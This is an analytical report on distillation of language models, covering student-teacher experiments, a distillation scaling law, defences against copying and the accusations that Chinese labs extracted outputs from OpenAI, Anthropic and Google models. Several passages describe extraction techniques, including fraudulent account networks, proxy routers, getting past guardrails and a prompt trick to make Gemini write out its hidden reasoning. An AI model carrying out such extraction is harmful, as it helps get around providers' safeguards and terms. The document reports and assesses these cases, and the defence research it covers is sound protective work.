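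Such experiments are cheap to repeat, and because they hold everything else fixed, they are good at showing whether one kind of training text transfers more ability than another. They can't show how much a large lab would gain, because the lab's model has a very different starting point. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student solves 87% of GSM8K, so a lab that can build its equal would learn almost nothing from the test. The open question for such a lab is whether training on a rival's answers helps with problems its own model mostly fails. A 3-billion-parameter student can't settle this, because it fails those problems whatever text it is trained on.

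There is less evidence on longer tasks, and it is less encouraging. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter student trained on a 27-billion-parameter teacher's records of successful software repairs and changes. The student solved an average of 23.0 of 46 tasks over three runs, compared with 20.0 for the same model without that training. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish a gain. Training on every action in the records gave worse results than training only on the file edits, presumably because many of the actions an agent takes while working toward a fix are not worth copying. The set of examples was small and the training cut long records short, so a lab with more data and better tools might well do better.

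### When teacher and student share an origin

In some experiments, ability passes even through text unrelated to it, but only under conditions that a rival can seldom meet. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher made by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight Alibaba model, to count letters. The teacher then answered 11,000 general instructions that did not involve counting, and researchers trained an unmodified copy of the same Qwen model on the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the unmodified model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%. When the researchers fine-tuned only one part of the teacher's network, its attention weights, the student reached 59.8%.

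A Nemotron model of similar size, from a different family, scored 9.5% on letter counting after training on the teacher's answers, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron was able to learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%. Only a model with the same starting weights could pick up whatever signal the ordinary answers held. Rival companies usually pretrain their own models, so they should expect to gain only what the text visibly contains.

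*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a similar spillover in on-policy distillation, where the teacher gives its probabilities for text that the student wrote. Students trained this way on only programming or science questions generally improved at mathematics too, and there was some transfer even from prompts that only tested following instructions. How closely the teacher and student were related in their later training could matter more than the subject of the questions. The finding is mainly useful to a company that has its own teacher or an open-weight one.

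### A scaling law for distillation

Most of these experiments test only a few students. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained many students and fitted a formula that predicts how good a student will be. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens from English web pages. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, which is soft-target distillation, so the results don't carry over directly to a lab that fine-tunes on a rival's answers.

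Their measure of quality is cross-entropy, the average of the penalty −log *q* per token on text that the model did not train on. Lower is better. The formula is

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\,\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\,\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $L_S$ is the student's cross-entropy, $L_T$ the teacher's, $N_S$ the number of weights in the student and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the cross-entropy that the same student would have reached by ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. The remaining symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

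In the formula, the student's level is the teacher's plus a shortfall. The last bracket makes the shortfall smaller as the student gets more weights or more data, with diminishing returns to both. A small student soon stops gaining from extra tokens because they don't reduce the term with $N_S$. The factors in front of that bracket make the shortfall larger as the teacher improves, since a very good model is harder for a small one to imitate. How fast the shortfall grows depends on how the teacher compares with what the student could have become without a teacher.

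A better teacher therefore has two opposing effects. It lowers the first term and raises the second. Write *K* for the last bracket, raised to its power γ. If the teacher is far ahead of the student, the formula is close to

$$L_S \approx L_T + \frac{K}{L_T^{\,c_0}}$$

which is smallest when $L_T = (c_0 K)^{1/(1+c_0)}$. Beyond that point a stronger teacher produces a worse student, an effect that researchers call the capacity gap. A larger student or more data makes *K* smaller and moves the best choice towards a stronger teacher. Busbridge and colleagues saw this in their experiments as well as in the formula, which matched their measurements to within about 1%. They also found that the teacher's size and training data matter only through its cross-entropy, so a small, thoroughly trained teacher does as well as a large one of equal quality.

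Distillation beat ordinary pretraining when the student trained on a modest number of tokens. With enough data or compute, ordinary pretraining always caught up, though larger students needed more of either before it did. Busbridge and colleagues advise skipping the teacher if it would have to be trained first and used for only one student. A lab that copies a rival avoids that expense because the rival has already paid to train the teacher.

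R1's students fit the general pattern, since the smaller ones fall further short of the teacher. They can't confirm the capacity gap, because that would take several teachers of different strengths. A capacity gap could explain why the Llama student learned about as much from a 7-billion-weight teacher as from commercial models, but so could an easy test. The formula also predicts cross-entropy on web text, and nobody has shown how to convert that into science exam scores. Most of the labs under suspicion train models many times larger than 12.6 billion weights.

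### Hiding, summarising and altering the answers

If much of the benefit comes from the teacher's written reasoning, the model's owner can try to withhold or corrupt it. The copier in the figures below trains on the answers largely as received, and defences tested against such a simple copier can look stronger than they are.

In the Llama experiment on GSM8K, the student scored only 3.43% when trained on answers without the working. Summarising the working protected much less than withholding it. The same student reached between 52% and 55% when trained on text that, according to Allouah and colleagues, was already a summary of the commercial models' reasoning. They conclude that summarising alone should not count as a solution.

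Jiang compared nine ways of changing the teacher's output. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training set had 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended requests. To estimate how much the changes would harm answers for honest users, Jiang also ran the teacher's altered answers through the same tests. MT-Bench, in the table, is a set of conversations that another model marks out of 10.

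| Change to the teacher's output | Student, MATH500 | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher's own MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 8.20 | 78% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 8.41 | 72% |
| Deliberately wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Cut off after 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 8.11 | 75% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 7.74 | 13% |

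Removing the teacher's working was the only defence that made much difference to the student, and only in mathematics. The student's programming score stayed between 89% and 94% under every defence, perhaps because a finished program already contains its own reasoning. Paraphrasing failed even at its heaviest setting, and it made the teacher's programming answers worse for honest users.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, Jiang did not test the student before training in any of the ten experiments, so it may already have had most of the ability behind its 67.8% score. That would explain why wrong answers to 30% of the prompts did so little harm. Second, the teacher's score fell from 78% to 13% when Jiang removed the working. Removing the steps from a finished response should leave its final answer, and therefore its score, unchanged. The procedure seems to have lost or changed many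 of the answers as well. If so, the student trained on a lot of faulty material, and the 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning.

Other defences act while the teacher is writing. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, steers the teacher away from tokens that would help a small stand-in model to learn. Allouah and colleagues offer a cheaper method, called Product-of-Experts, which also uses a stand-in but needs only its probabilities. The teacher draws each token from

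$$p(\text{token}) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma}\; p_{\text{stand-in}}^{\,\gamma}$$

so that tokens which only the teacher favours become rarer. Suppose that there are two candidate tokens, and the teacher gives them 90% and 10% where the stand-in gives them 20% and 80%. At γ = 0.65, the setting for GSM8K, the teacher's preferred token drops to about 47%.

| Defence | Teacher, GSM8K | Student, GSM8K | Teacher, MATH | Student, MATH | Time to generate (GSM8K, MATH) |
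|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 62% | 15% | 1×, 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 61% | 9% | 2.9×, 3.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 60% | 9% | 1.6×, 2.3× |

Honest users lose up to 6 points of accuracy, wait longer and get worse explanations. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how easily a reader could check each trace, and compared its ratings with a person's on 30 examples. Product-of-Experts kept more of the traces readable than antidistillation sampling did. The settings are also sensitive. When the researchers swapped the stand-in for a smaller one without retuning, antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's own GSM8K score to 21%.

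Rewriting a teacher's traces can also make them less useful to users, even when the teacher's accuracy holds up. Ma and colleagues reported in 2026 that rewriting the traces cut a Llama student's GSM8K score from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's accuracy rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues inspected the rewritten traces that Ma's team had published and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2. For most questions, the rewriting had effectively deleted the reasoning, leaving nothing for a user who wanted to follow the solution.

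Ngo and Chattopadhyay try to spare honest users by altering only the answers sent to suspected copiers. The owner identifies in advance which direction in the model's internal activations corresponds to a certain writing style, and adds a small amount of it while the model generates. Ngo and Chattopadhyay used four styles: terse informal notes, an irrelevant digression, a wrong start that the model then corrects, and dense jargon. The final answer usually stays correct. Their teacher model was Google's Gemma 3 12B, and generation took 18% longer in one of their speed tests.

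The students' scores fell less than in the other experiments. On GSM8K, the scores of three students with between 3 and 8 billion weights fell by 9% to a little over 11%, and that of Qwen3-8B, the strongest student, fell by 6% to 7%. Scores fell much less on multiple-choice tests. A single style could do more harm than the mixture, and digressions alone lowered one student's GSM8K score by up to 32%. With the same teacher, 19% of responses had no final answer under antidistillation sampling, compared with 1% for the altered styles.

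This defence depends on the owner recognising the copier. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered half of the training answers, the students did about as well as with none altered, and the damage became pronounced only at three-quarters. A copier who spreads requests over many accounts and escapes notice on half of them would therefore lose almost nothing. The researchers assumed a working detector and left the problem of honest customers flagged by mistake to future work. Those customers would also get the digressions and jargon, such as "pecuniary remittance" in the answer to a primary-school word problem.

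## OpenAI's claims about DeepSeek and DeepSeek's replies

The first big public accusation was also weakest on who had done the copying. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its general-purpose model V3 on 26 December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek said that R1 rivalled the best American models and had cost far less to build. On 27 January, American technology shares lost almost $1 trillion. Within two days, OpenAI told reporters that DeepSeek might have trained on answers from OpenAI's models.

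### The claims of January 2025

OpenAI first told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to the summary in Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025). It declined to describe the evidence, according to investingLive (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) quotes a more careful statement that OpenAI gave to other reporters. In it, OpenAI said it knew that groups in China were trying to replicate American models, including by distillation, but was still "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models".

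The most concrete early evidence came from Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft told OpenAI. The timing fits, since OpenAI had released o1-preview on 12 September and answers collected that autumn could have reached DeepSeek in time for V3's later training or for R1.

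But Bloomberg's sources gave no figure for the "large amount", and the link to DeepSeek was only a belief. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, declined to comment. A supplier can also tell from its logs only that somebody took the answers, not what that person did with them.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, went further on Fox News on 28 January, saying there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He gave no details. He may have seen evidence that was not public, but nobody outside the government could check that. Semafor reported that he called theft of intellectual property only "possible". The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune story, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, stated his claim as fact and attributed it to him only at the end.

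Others objected that OpenAI had little standing to complain. 404 Media pointed out that OpenAI was accusing a rival of using its data unfairly and without payment, as writers and publishers had long accused OpenAI of doing. That is a fair criticism, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek collected answers from OpenAI's models.

Later writers made the January claims sound stronger than they were. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed in January 2025 that R1 had been partly trained on ChatGPT. On the record, OpenAI had spoken only of evidence and a suspicion, and Microsoft had said nothing.

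### The House committee's finding, April 2025

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional panel that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee relied largely on information from DeepSeek's competitors. According to Mintz (2025), a law firm that summarised the findings, leading American AI companies told the committee they had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had distilled their models.

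The companies did add some detail, saying that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts for American models, CyberScoop reported. Drawing on OpenAI's testimony, the committee wrote that the employees had got around OpenAI's guardrails to extract the models' reasoning, according to Calcalist. This is the most serious of the early claims, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, and a rival building a reasoning model would want those traces more than ordinary answers. However, the committee said only that such outputs "can be used" in distillation.

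A year later, Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told the same committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that independent reporting had corroborated its conclusion. He cited a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's investigation and Nolan's story about Sacks, so the corroboration came from the accusers. He also gave two estimates of scale that are hard to reconcile. He said that the copying was so extensive that V3 often called itself ChatGPT, but also that DeepSeek's researchers had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. The R1 paper, which he cited for the second estimate, does describe a small set of starting examples, but DeepSeek's researchers say that they made it from the attempts of their own model R1-Zero.

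### DeepSeek's reply in Nature

DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions in January 2025. DeepSeek gave its fullest reply that September, when Nature published the R1 paper with the referees' comments and DeepSeek's responses. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. In the supplement, they admitted that V3's web data contained many answers from those models, but said they had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown" phase, the last part of pretraining. They said all the data in that phase came from ordinary web crawling.

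DeepSeek used the word "distilled" for the smaller Qwen and Llama models it trained on answers from its own model, R1. Some readers mistook the word for an admission that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples and one phase of pretraining. It leaves open whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to write V3's ordinary fine-tuning examples, grade answers or clean data. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so readers have to rely on the company's account of what was in it.

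One of the paper's experiments does support DeepSeek's account. In August 2024, a month before o1-preview came out, Alibaba released the 7-billion-weight mathematics model that DeepSeek's researchers later improved by reinforcement learning, so Alibaba's model could not have been trained on o1's text. The experiment shows that DeepSeek's method can produce long reasoning without a reasoning model as teacher, but not that DeepSeek trained R1 without one. R1 scored more than three times as high on AIME as the improved model.

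### Picking up a rival's text by accident

Since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, people have posted its answers on forums, in blog posts, in homework collections and on sites for sharing conversations. Crawlers that gather web pages for pretraining collect these answers too, and the people who post them often don't say which model wrote them. A lab can filter out obvious cases, such as pages containing "As a large language model", but it can't reliably find the rest. If it also uses a program to prefer clear, well-organised pages, it may unintentionally raise the share of ChatGPT's text in its training data.

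Even a tiny share of V3's pretraining data is a lot of text. DeepSeek reports pretraining the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If one token in a thousand came from an OpenAI model, that would be nearly 15 billion tokens, three-quarters of what Lambert's team used for all of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. Token for token, the web text must be much less useful, because it is a random mixture of subjects and quality, while a lab that buys answers chooses the questions and throws away the bad replies.

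Accidental collection explains some of the evidence against DeepSeek quite well. When a web page quotes an AI assistant naming itself, the name is very often ChatGPT, so a model trained on many such pages may give the same name unless later training firmly teaches it another. V3 calling itself ChatGPT is therefore consistent with both accidental collection and deliberate copying, and Mahmood was wrong to treat it as a measure of how much DeepSeek had copied.

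The same explanation can't account for extracted reasoning. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3's pretraining data, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so that data can't include reasoning from OpenAI's first reasoning models. If DeepSeek's employees did extract and use such reasoning, it must have entered training after V3's pretraining, most likely as fine-tuning examples for R1. DeepSeek denied this to the referees, directly contradicting the House committee.

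Neither side discusses a middle case much. Researchers have published large sets of answers from OpenAI's models for anyone to download, including the 52,000 examples behind Alpaca. A lab that fine-tunes on such a set has chosen to train on a rival's outputs without ever opening an account with the rival or agreeing to its terms.

### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo, *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*, which was mostly about recent conduct. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times, the copying was meant to train the next generation of R1, and OpenAI complained of "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defences.

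According to a Reuters report quoted by The News, OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees finding ways around its access restrictions, partly through third-party routers, which pass requests on and hide their source. OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from American models for distillation, and it described networks of unauthorised resellers.

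OpenAI probably has different evidence for the two claims. It can see accounts and requests on its own service, and Bloomberg attributes the finding about routers to an internal review. The claim about code covers "US AI models" in general, including models whose logs OpenAI doesn't have. Other companies may have shared information, or someone inside DeepSeek may have talked, but Bloomberg doesn't explain how OpenAI knew.

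Some of the conduct has innocent explanations. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in mainland China, so a DeepSeek employee who wanted to use GPT-5 for any purpose would have to disguise where the request came from. Automated requests are also normal in AI research, and DeepSeek's papers compare its models with OpenAI's on many tests. The number of requests would help distinguish testing from collecting training data, since testing takes thousands of requests and building a training set can take hundreds of thousands. Bloomberg's report doesn't include the number of requests or accounts.

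Occasional testing of a rival's model hardly requires a series of new methods for getting past its defences. OpenAI's claims, if accurate, make deliberate collection of its models' answers likely. They don't establish that the answers went into a training set, that DeepSeek used that set for a model it released, or that the answers improved the model.

OpenAI also described a change in technique, though it did not attribute all of it to DeepSeek. According to Mahmood's account of the memo, copiers now use "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", and have OpenAI's models filter data and imitate human feedback as well as write answers. If that is right, the resulting training data may contain little of OpenAI's own text, which would make the copying harder to prove from the data alone. OpenAI reported behaviour consistent with distillation at several major Chinese developers and some university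 laboratories, and some activity from Russia.

The memo also served a commercial purpose. OpenAI sells subscriptions while DeepSeek gives its chatbot away, and OpenAI asked the government to help industry set norms for defending against distillation. OpenAI declined to discuss the memo with reporters, and DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said the same day that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", but the memo's claims about routers and code concerned DeepSeek's later conduct.

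Toner (2026) assessed the companies' claims in Senate testimony that April. She runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but concluded that public information did not show how much this had contributed to Chinese AI. She identified Anthropic's report, not OpenAI's, as the most detailed.

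### The dates in the American agencies' advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek in their own name, as part of an advisory about six Chinese companies. They wrote that DeepSeek had collected data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". The release dates don't fit this claim. The table pairs each of ten of the American models with the first release in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 lines that came at least four weeks later. Four weeks is a short time to collect answers, filter them, train on them and test the result.

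| American model | Public release | First V3 or R1 release at least four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
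| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, 22 September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, 22 September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The other two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or the small GPT-4.1 models, released in April 2025.

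At least eight of the twelve models had not been publicly released when DeepSeek released R1, and the original V3 came out even earlier. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025 by any reasonable definition. Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as DeepSeek's experimental V3.2-Exp, so the first release in the V3 and R1 lines that could have used Sonnet 4.5's answers was the finished V3.2 in December.

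Read charitably, "R1 and V3" refers to two families of models. V3.1 and V3.2 belong to the V3 line, and R1-0528 is an update of R1. Every model on the list could then have contributed to some DeepSeek release, and the only error is the end of the period, which should have been late September 2025 or later. It is likely that the agencies had records of DeepSeek collecting from these models over about a year, and that somebody drafting the advisory attached them to the two names readers would know. The mistake is a poor reason to think that the collection never happened, but it weakens the passage as evidence about the original R1, the model that started the dispute. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small GPT-4 variant could have helped to train it.

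The list also oddly leaves out o1, the model whose hidden reasoning would have been most useful to DeepSeek in late 2024. The agencies say DeepSeek targeted skills including legal work, creative writing, tool use and question answering. They do not list mathematics or competitive programming, the skills R1 became known for, although they do list mathematics for Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Elsewhere they write that DeepSeek sought reasoning ability for R1, but the details they give better fit the general-purpose models of 2025.

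The agencies give no count of exchanges in the DeepSeek passage, and they cite a source only for DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million. They call that figure misleading because it excludes the cost of the data. They may well have better evidence that they keep secret, since intelligence agencies rarely publish how they know something.

### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government responded on 9 September 2026. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the American claims groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the claims as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly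 opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry accused the United States of politicising a normal technical and commercial matter. At the Foreign Ministry, Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

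Calling the accusations "groundless" disputes the facts, while calling distillation "common practice" accepts that it happens but denies that it is wrong. The second defence is sound for distillation in general, as the American agencies acknowledge, but it doesn't answer the complaint that DeepSeek's staff hid their identities to use a service that was closed to them. According to the advisory, R1 learned from models that were released months after R1 itself. The ministry could have pointed this out, but in the statements that Chinese state media carried, it kept to general principles.

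### Records that could settle the matter

The companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI should have the questions and replies for suspect accounts, if it kept them, along with the times, payment details and network addresses. Those could show who collected what, and whether they did so before December 2024. DeepSeek should have its fine-tuning data, a record of where each part came from, the code that prepared it and a copy of its web crawl.

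Comparing the two sets would be decisive, because models draw their tokens at random and long replies are practically unique. If each token in a 500-token reply from OpenAI's model had, on average, an 80% probability, the chance of the model writing the same reply again would be about one in 10⁴⁸. An identical reply in DeepSeek's data must therefore have come from the original, directly or through someone who had copied or published it.

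An investigator would then check where the matches appeared in DeepSeek's data and whether the replies had ever been on the web. Matches scattered through the pretraining crawl, on public pages, would support DeepSeek's account. Thousands of unpublished replies in the fine-tuning data, all sent to the accounts that OpenAI suspects, would prove deliberate collection. Rewritten replies would be harder to match, though the questions might still identify them.

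Neither company has much reason to hand such records to the other. A neutral auditor could compare them under a confidentiality agreement, as Toner recommends for other sensitive information about AI development. A court could order the comparison if it had jurisdiction over DeepSeek.

OpenAI could partly test its claim on its own. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1, so OpenAI can run both models and compute the probability they give to any text. It could compare the replies it sent to the suspect accounts with similar replies that it sent to other customers and that never became public. If R1 consistently gave the first group higher probability, and older models showed no such difference, that would be good evidence that DeepSeek had trained on those replies. A null result would be weaker evidence that it had not, because R1's long reinforcement learning could have removed the traces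 of individual examples.

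## Accusations by Anthropic, Google and the US government

OpenAI gave hardly any figures in its public case against DeepSeek. From February 2026, other accusers began to publish figures and accuse more companies. Anthropic counted the exchanges it attributed to four Chinese developers, Google described a campaign against its Gemini models, and in September three American security agencies listed the models that six Chinese companies had allegedly copied from.

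### Anthropic's counts

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters).

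| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

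"Agentic" describes work that a model does over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the February total, and DeepSeek, which had attracted most of the public attention, for less than 1%. All the counts come from Anthropic's own logs. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a collection of the figures by the American think tank SCSP, describes them as "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts".

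Anthropic said it had linked each of the February campaigns to a lab with "high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. This is much better evidence of who sent the requests than OpenAI had made public. But Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the matches.

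DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. The requests are the best evidence of what the labs wanted. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine, step by step, the reasoning behind it. Claude's reply is a plausible reconstruction, not its hidden reasoning trace, but student models learn most from worked solutions, and it is hard to think of a reason other than training to ask for them in bulk. Other prompts asked for safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects.

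The case against MiniMax is harder to judge. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A lab collecting training data would do that, but so would programmers who wanted the best coding assistant. American security agencies later wrote that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Such tools send a request for almost every step they take, so 300 engineers making 200 requests a day would reach 6 million exchanges in 100 days. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, but it doesn't say how many of the 13 million exchanges were ordinary work.

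Resellers also make the counting harder. The labs reached Claude through proxy services that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic did not explain how it told the requests apart. If that network's accounts were included in the count, most of the 24,000 belonged to a reseller rather than a lab.

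The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. An account used at that rate looks like an ordinary customer's, which is presumably why the operators used so many accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Anthropic had its own reasons for publicising the accusations. It has long supported limits on chip sales to China, and in February it argued that the Chinese labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, so people were wrong to take that progress as proof that the limits don't work. In its June letter, sent before a Senate hearing on AI, Anthropic warned that distillation would help China catch up with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations. These motives don't make the counts wrong, but the claim about dependence can't be established from Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic gave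 the public no way to test it.

### Google's report

Google published its own account on 12 February 2026, the day OpenAI sent its memo to the House committee. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning traces, which Google normally summarises before showing them to users. The prompts told Gemini that the language of its "thinking content" had to match the user's language, apparently to make it write out its full reasoning in the reply. Google found over 100,000 such prompts and inferred from the breadth of the questions that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces.

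The campaign was small. At the rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, 100,000 exchanges would take about four hours, and a university group could afford that many. Google named no company or country. It said that private companies and researchers all over the world had attempted extraction, and that it had not seen government-backed hacking groups attack its models directly. Google sells distillation tools to its cloud customers, so it objects only to people distilling Gemini without permission.

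### The White House memo

On 23 April the heads of federal agencies received a memo about distillation from Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running industrial-scale campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, with prompts designed to get past the models' safeguards. He named no company, as Defense One (2026) noted. He conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. The memo contained no evidence that readers could use to test the accusation.

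According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an analysis by a supporter of sanctions, the memo committed the government to share what it knew with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good practice for detection, and "explore" ways of holding the copiers accountable. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

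The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China took intellectual property seriously and opposed "unjustified suppression" of its companies. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims groundless, according to O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). O'Brien also quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the accusation could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing.

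### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early the following year, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). On 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). He also said Moonshot had used an internal platform that switched between means of access to avoid detection, according to Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the alleged copying "a heist", and Anthropic's head of public policy thanked Kratsios.

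Officials did not publish the information. The number and dates of the requests would have been especially useful because the two models launched so close together. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3. Moonshot had even less time than that, because on 12 June the Commerce Department restricted Fable over fears that Chinese military intelligence might use it, and Anthropic responded by disabling the model worldwide. Anthropic's critics count public access from 1 July. Fable was therefore available for about three days in June and two weeks in July before K3.

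*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to the US accusation of IP theft by joking that his company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Other AI experts called the accusation "political" and "reckless", said officials had offered no evidence, and argued that copying outputs isn't theft because nobody holds copyright in them.

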